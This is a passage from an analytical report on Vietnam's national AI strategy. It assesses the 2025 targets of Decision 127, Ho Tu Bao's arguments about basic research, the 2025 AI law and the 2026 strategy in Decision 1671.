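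This makes another of his questions rather misleading. He asks why China spends "only" 6% of its research money on basic research. The share is presumably low partly because Chinese companies do so much development work. And 6% of China's research budget is far more than Vietnam spends on all research, so Vietnam could copy the percentage and still have almost no basic research.

### The case for protecting basic research

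Ho Tu Bao knew that other scientists in Vietnam worried about basic research. His 2016 paper cites articles that two physicists, Đào Tiến Khoa and Pierre Darriulat, published that year in the magazine *Tia Sáng*. Darriulat's is titled "The importance of basic research in developing countries". Ho Tu Bao cites the articles as evidence that Vietnam had always held basic science in high regard, without answering them point by point.

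But he accepts much of the case. He writes that lecturers who do research understand their subject better and pass this on to students, whatever the level of their results. Good results need time, decent conditions and a salary that lets people concentrate. He wants universities to receive more research money, and calls this a saving because the country otherwise wastes people it has trained at great expense. The strategy's target of 10 key research and training institutions could have served this purpose if it had come with money for researchers' time as well as for buildings and equipment.

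His own career provides a stronger argument. On another version of the lecture's slides, he quotes a 1984 letter he received as a student in Paris, in which Professor Phan Đình Diệu advised him to move into AI if he could, "because that is the future of informatics". Vietnam was very poor then, and probably no Vietnamese company was looking for an AI researcher. A rule that doctoral students must work on the country's immediate needs would probably have sent him into another field, and the government could not have consulted him as an AI expert in 2020.

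By the same reasoning, if most Vietnamese firms do no research and feel little need for it, as he argues, their current demands are a poor guide to the research the country will need in ten years. A doctorate takes several years and a research career lasts decades, so students who learn only what firms request today may have to start again when the technology changes, as the builders of expert systems did.

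Ho Tu Bao divides basic research into two kinds. One seeks understanding with no connection to any application, and the other lays the groundwork for applied research without being tied to a particular use. He thinks Vietnam should concentrate on the second kind, in fields that matter for its development and that nobody else is studying. The 2025 lecture's example of the first kind is a proof of the fundamental lemma in the Langlands programme, a deep problem in pure mathematics. Its example of the second is a soil map of Vietnam. The proof is available to everyone once someone publishes it, but no foreign university is likely to make the soil map.

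This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but the example of the lemma doesn't fit it well, because nobody could have justified the proof in advance by its benefits for Vietnamese data science. Ngô Bảo Châu, a Vietnamese mathematician working abroad, won the Fields Medal in 2010 for proving the lemma. The government founded VIASM soon afterwards with him as its scientific director, and Ho Tu Bao's data science laboratory is part of that institute.

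Published knowledge is also less freely available than the rule assumes, because a country needs people who can understand it. Ho Tu Bao makes a similar point about imported technology, saying that companies often buy the wrong equipment and that university researchers could help them choose and master the right equipment. To do that in a fast-moving field like machine learning, some of those researchers have to work on problems that people abroad are also studying.

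## What became of the strategy by 2026

Decision 127 set its first targets for 2025 and told the Ministry of Science and Technology to review the results. OECD's *Ban hành Chiến lược quốc gia về nghiên cứu, phát triển*, the strategy's entry in an international database of AI policies, lists it as not evaluated. Such entries often go out of date, so the ministry may have finished a review that the database doesn't show. Other evidence gives these results:

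| Target for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Top 5 in ASEAN | Met on the Oxford Insights index, though the decision named no measure |
| Top 60 in the world | Met on the same index |
| 1 national centre for big data storage and high-performance computing | Met for storage, doubtful for computing |
| 5 AI brands with a regional reputation | Impossible to judge without a measure of reputation |
| 10 key research and training institutions, new or upgraded | Impossible to judge without a definition of "upgraded" |
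| 2 national AI innovation centres | Unclear |
| Wide use of AI in public administration, to cut waiting times and costs | Use had begun, but its effects are unknown |

### The rankings

Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) placed Vietnam 45th of 195 countries in the 2025 edition of Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index. Vietnam came fifth in ASEAN, behind Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines. On this index, it met both of its ranking targets for 2025 and had already met its 2030 target of ranking in the world's top 50.

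Vietnam was already in the top 60 in 2022, when it ranked 55th, according to DTiNews' *Vietnam Government's ranked 59th in AI readiness*. For 2023, that article ranks Vietnam 59th, while Việt Nam Hội nhập's nearly identical *Viet Nam Government's ranked 39th in AI readiness* ranks it 39th. Both articles give a score of 54.48, and either rank meets the target, so the discrepancy matters only for measuring progress.

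Progress is hard to measure because Oxford Insights changed what its index measures. Earlier editions assessed how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition assesses how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, which also covers areas such as support for industry and protection against harm. Some of Vietnam's rise since 2023 may come from the new method.

The target was also about AI research, development and application, whereas the index is about governments. The part of the index closest to the target is a group of indicators called "Development and Diffusion", which covers the AI industry, skilled people and the spread of the technology. Sorting the countries by that score alone puts Vietnam 36th in the world and fourth in ASEAN, which would meet even the 2030 targets. But Vietnam's score is only 47 out of 100, so its high rank partly reflects how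 poorly most countries did.

The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' report on Vietnam's AI industry, *越南人工智能产业报告* (2026), gives the same two ranks and adds a score of 10.66 for computing power. The ranks match the original, but its table of results has no separate computing score, only a broader score of 57.41 for AI infrastructure, which combines computing with data and other technical systems. The 10.66 may come from the more detailed data set that Oxford Insights offers for download, in which case both numbers could be right.

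### Centres, companies and offices

Prime Minister Phạm Minh Chính launched National Data Centre No. 1 on 18 August 2025, as a photograph in VietnamPlus' *PM approves national data strategy to drive digital government* shows. This gave Vietnam a national centre for storing data, but there is less reason to think it had the high-performance computing the target also called for. A 2025 draft government decision still set a 2030 goal of three state computing centres with a total of at least 20,000 graphics processors (the chips most used to train AI).

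Private companies had moved faster. According to the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, FPT was running two "AI factories" with advanced Nvidia processors, one in Vietnam and one in Japan. University researchers could perhaps rent time on such machines if their budgets allowed.

The number of AI companies grew quickly, although sources differ on the total. In Nhan Dan, the Communist Party's newspaper, the Intel executive Sarah Kemp put AI startups at about 60 in 2021 and 278 in 2024. The Shanghai report gives 765, including machine-learning startups. Neither number measures how many Vietnamese brands had a regional reputation, and if the government named five, probably no one could disprove it.

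The research institutions are also hard to count, but there is some evidence of their condition. *Toàn cảnh ứng dụng trí tuệ nhân tạo tại Việt Nam* (2026) ("The landscape of AI use in Vietnam") reports that Vietnam National University, Hanoi collected data from more than 50 companies, 127 research institutes and universities, and 142 organisations that use AI for its 2025 annual report on AI. The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences cites the university's findings that 51% of the institutions that train AI staff lacked suitable training data, half of AI suppliers could rarely or never get standard data sets, and 45% of suppliers were short of highly skilled people. Vu Ha Van complained in 2021 that students had little access to real data, and about half the institutions in the survey still had this problem four years later.

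Thairath's *Vietnams Ambition to Become the Asia-Pacific AI Expertise Hub* reports that UNESCO's October 2025 assessment counted more than 4,000 AI-related publications by Vietnamese researchers in 2023. Compared with the 525 papers of 2018, that would be growth of about 50% a year, far above the 20% the ministry's study had proposed. But "AI-related" is a loose category, and a broader definition probably accounts for part of the increase.

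By March 2025, several central and local government agencies had begun to use AI. UNDP's *Viet Nam Accelerates AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2025) includes virtual assistants, facial recognition and traffic monitoring among its examples. That year Da Nang introduced an assistant that answers questions about 2,102 administrative procedures. These examples do not show whether people waited less or offices spent less.

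The university's survey cannot fill this gap. It found that 43% of respondents used AI regularly and another 19% fairly regularly, but many of the organisations were in the sample because they already used AI. Even in this sample, 30% of organisations spent less than 50 million dong (about $2,000) a year on AI, which is enough for some subscriptions but hardly enough to rebuild a service around AI.

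### From amendment to AI law

The Politburo had meanwhile raised the country's ambitions with Resolution 57 in December 2024. One of its goals was for Vietnam to be in ASEAN's top three for skilled people in AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology responded at first by proposing to amend Decision 127.

The draft amendment, Thủ tướng Chính phủ's *Sửa đổi, bổ sung Chiến lược quốc gia về nghiên cứu* (2025), would have corrected several weaknesses in the 2021 text. It specified that the rankings would measure government readiness for AI. It set targets of 1,000 leading experts and more than 50,000 AI specialists and engineers by 2030, and named three universities that should enter ASEAN's top 20. It also proposed spending fixed shares of existing funds on AI, including about 5% of the national science foundation's money and 20% of the national technology innovation fund's.

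The government appears to have dropped the amendment in favour of a new strategy. In September 2025, Minister Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng promised an updated strategy and an AI law by the end of the year, according to Lao Động's *Vietnam will have updated National AI Strategy and AI Law*. Only the law met that deadline. It is dated 10 December 2025, according to Thủ tướng Chính phủ's *Phê duyệt Chiến lược quốc gia về chuyển đổi số* (2026), and it took effect on 1 March 2026.

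The law regulates AI according to risk. A list the government issued in mid-2026 identifies high-risk systems in six fields: education, ethnic and religious affairs, health care, banking, justice and transport. Suppliers must have these systems assessed before they go into service and again after major changes. A program that recommends treatments from hospital records, the kind Ho Tu Bao had studied, might well be on such a list, in which case it would have to be assessed before hospitals could use it.

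The Prime Minister's plan for carrying out the law, Decision 367 of 28 February 2026, covers data and funding. It provides for a National AI Database at the National Data Centre, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Viet Nam to establish national AI development fund for 2026-2027 period* (2026). Ministries and local governments must connect their AI-related databases to it and follow common standards. The science ministry sets the data standards, and the Ministry of Public Security builds the infrastructure and handles security.

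The announcement does not specify who may use the database or what it will hold. The database could contain data for training AI, or mainly records about AI systems, which would help inspectors more than researchers.

The plan for a new AI fund was in doubt less than four months after Decision 367. Vân Trường (2026) reported in *Do not establish new artificial intelligence funds, take advantage of existing funds* that the science ministry, which had been due to set up the fund, proposed consulting the government again with a view to not creating it. The ministry was to study how existing funds could pay for AI work instead. Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng agreed to the proposal on 17 June 2026. His agreement set a direction but was not a final decision.

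### Decision 1671 beside Decision 127

Hồ Quốc Dũng signed the new strategy, Decision 1671, on 28 August 2026. It replaced Decision 127 and took effect the same day, according to *Chiến lược AI mới* (2026) in the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. The comparisons below with Ho Tu Bao's earlier requests are this report's own, not his opinion of the AI law or the new strategy.

The new strategy is more ambitious. By 2030, Vietnam is to rank among Southeast Asia's top three countries for AI research and development, up from the old target of fourth in ASEAN. The "AI economy" is to reach about 6% of gross domestic product, with $5 billion in exports, and labour productivity is to rise by 10–15% in industries that use AI. By 2045, the country is to rank in Asia's top ten (State Bank of Vietnam, 2026).

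The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences puts Vietnam's AI market at about $750 million in 2024, less than 0.2% of the economy. Reaching the 6% target in six years is plausible only if the government also counts much of the output of other industries that use AI as part of the AI economy.

Several targets measure how much AI is used. Every public employee is to use it for work each week, and AI is to help process every administrative file. An official can meet the weekly target by asking a chatbot one trivial question. The goal of raising satisfaction with AI-supported public services by at least 30% is closer to Ho Tu Bao's approach of starting from a job that somebody needs done, if someone measures satisfaction beforehand.

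Other parts of the new strategy match his examples better than Decision 127 did. One of its nine pillars is AI for small and medium-sized firms, household businesses and cooperatives. About 12% of small and medium-sized firms had tried AI in 2024, but under 5% were still using it a year later, according to the Shanghai report. (It is unclear whether that means 5% of all such firms or of those that tried it.) The main reasons were cost, technical difficulty and a lack of support, which the pillar can address only if it pays for advisers or shared services.

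The strategy also calls for at least eight Vietnamese-language AI models, which fits Ho Tu Bao's call for Vietnamese research on the language. But the number of models, like the number of open data sets in the old target, does not show whether anyone uses them.

Policy has come closest to what Ho Tu Bao asked for on data. Decision 127 set a target for the number of open data sets, while Decision 367 links public bodies' AI-related databases, and the separate national data strategy aims to bring every national and sectoral database into one system by 2030. These measures cover much of the public part of his plan. Getting companies to share data remains harder, because a firm may see no benefit in sharing information that could help a competitor.

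The newer laws also cover privacy, which his essay left out. Vietnam passed a personal data protection law in June 2025. Privacy was the most common concern about AI in the university's survey, named by 58% of respondents.

### People, research and money

Decision 1671 treats skilled people as the decisive foundation for AI. It calls for elite specialists, retraining for workers and basic AI skills for the whole population, a split that resembles Ho Tu Bao's division between builders and users. Seventeen days earlier, the government had approved a separate programme for the AI workforce, Decision 1528, according to VNA's *National programme on AI human resources development approved* (2026). He would presumably have wanted training to have its own programme.

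Ho Tu Bao may like the content of the training less. The strategy aims to shift from teaching single technical skills to teaching people to create products, services and practical value with AI. He also wanted research to lead to products, but he built his courses on statistics, algebra and other subjects whose practical value students may not see for years. A university that has to show products quickly might be tempted to cut these subjects first.

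The 2021 decision's research provisions focused on institutions. The new decision makes Vietnamese AI companies the main force in research, development and use. This directly addresses Ho Tu Bao's complaint that companies took almost no part in Vietnamese science, but calling them the main force does not give them a reason to do research.

The state now acts as the first customer for new technology and gives priority to AI products developed in Vietnam, as the Shanghai report describes. This purchasing could create some of the demand that Ho Tu Bao found missing in 2016, but it could also give large firms the kind of easy contracts he criticised in the same paper. Open competition for the contracts would reduce that risk, especially if small firms could win some of them.

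Policy now also reflects his wish for large programmes on a few national problems. At the June meeting that turned against the new fund, Hồ Quốc Dũng gave ministries three days to finish their proposals for strategic technologies tied to major national problems. The short deadline is useful for collecting proposals that ministries already have, but it leaves little time for the open calls and expert selection that Ho Tu Bao admired in Japan. Those could still follow once the government has chosen the problems.

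Responsibility is clearer than in 2021. For example, the State Bank of Vietnam must lead a task called "AI for banking" from 2026 to 2030. But the required result is only AI models, products and services for banks, so a single chatbot might meet the requirement.

Funding is still the weakest part of the strategy. The State Bank's summary of Decision 1671 lists "mobilising resources" among six groups of measures but, like Decision 127, gives no amount. If the government uses existing funds, AI will compete with other research for a small pool of money unless those funds grow. Vietnam spent only 0.42% of its gross domestic product on research and development in 2021, according to a UNESCO figure cited in the Shanghai report. Fixed shares like those in the 2025 draft would let researchers plan several years ahead, but the money guaranteed for AI would come out of something else, quite possibly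 the basic research that Ho Tu Bao wanted universities to keep doing.
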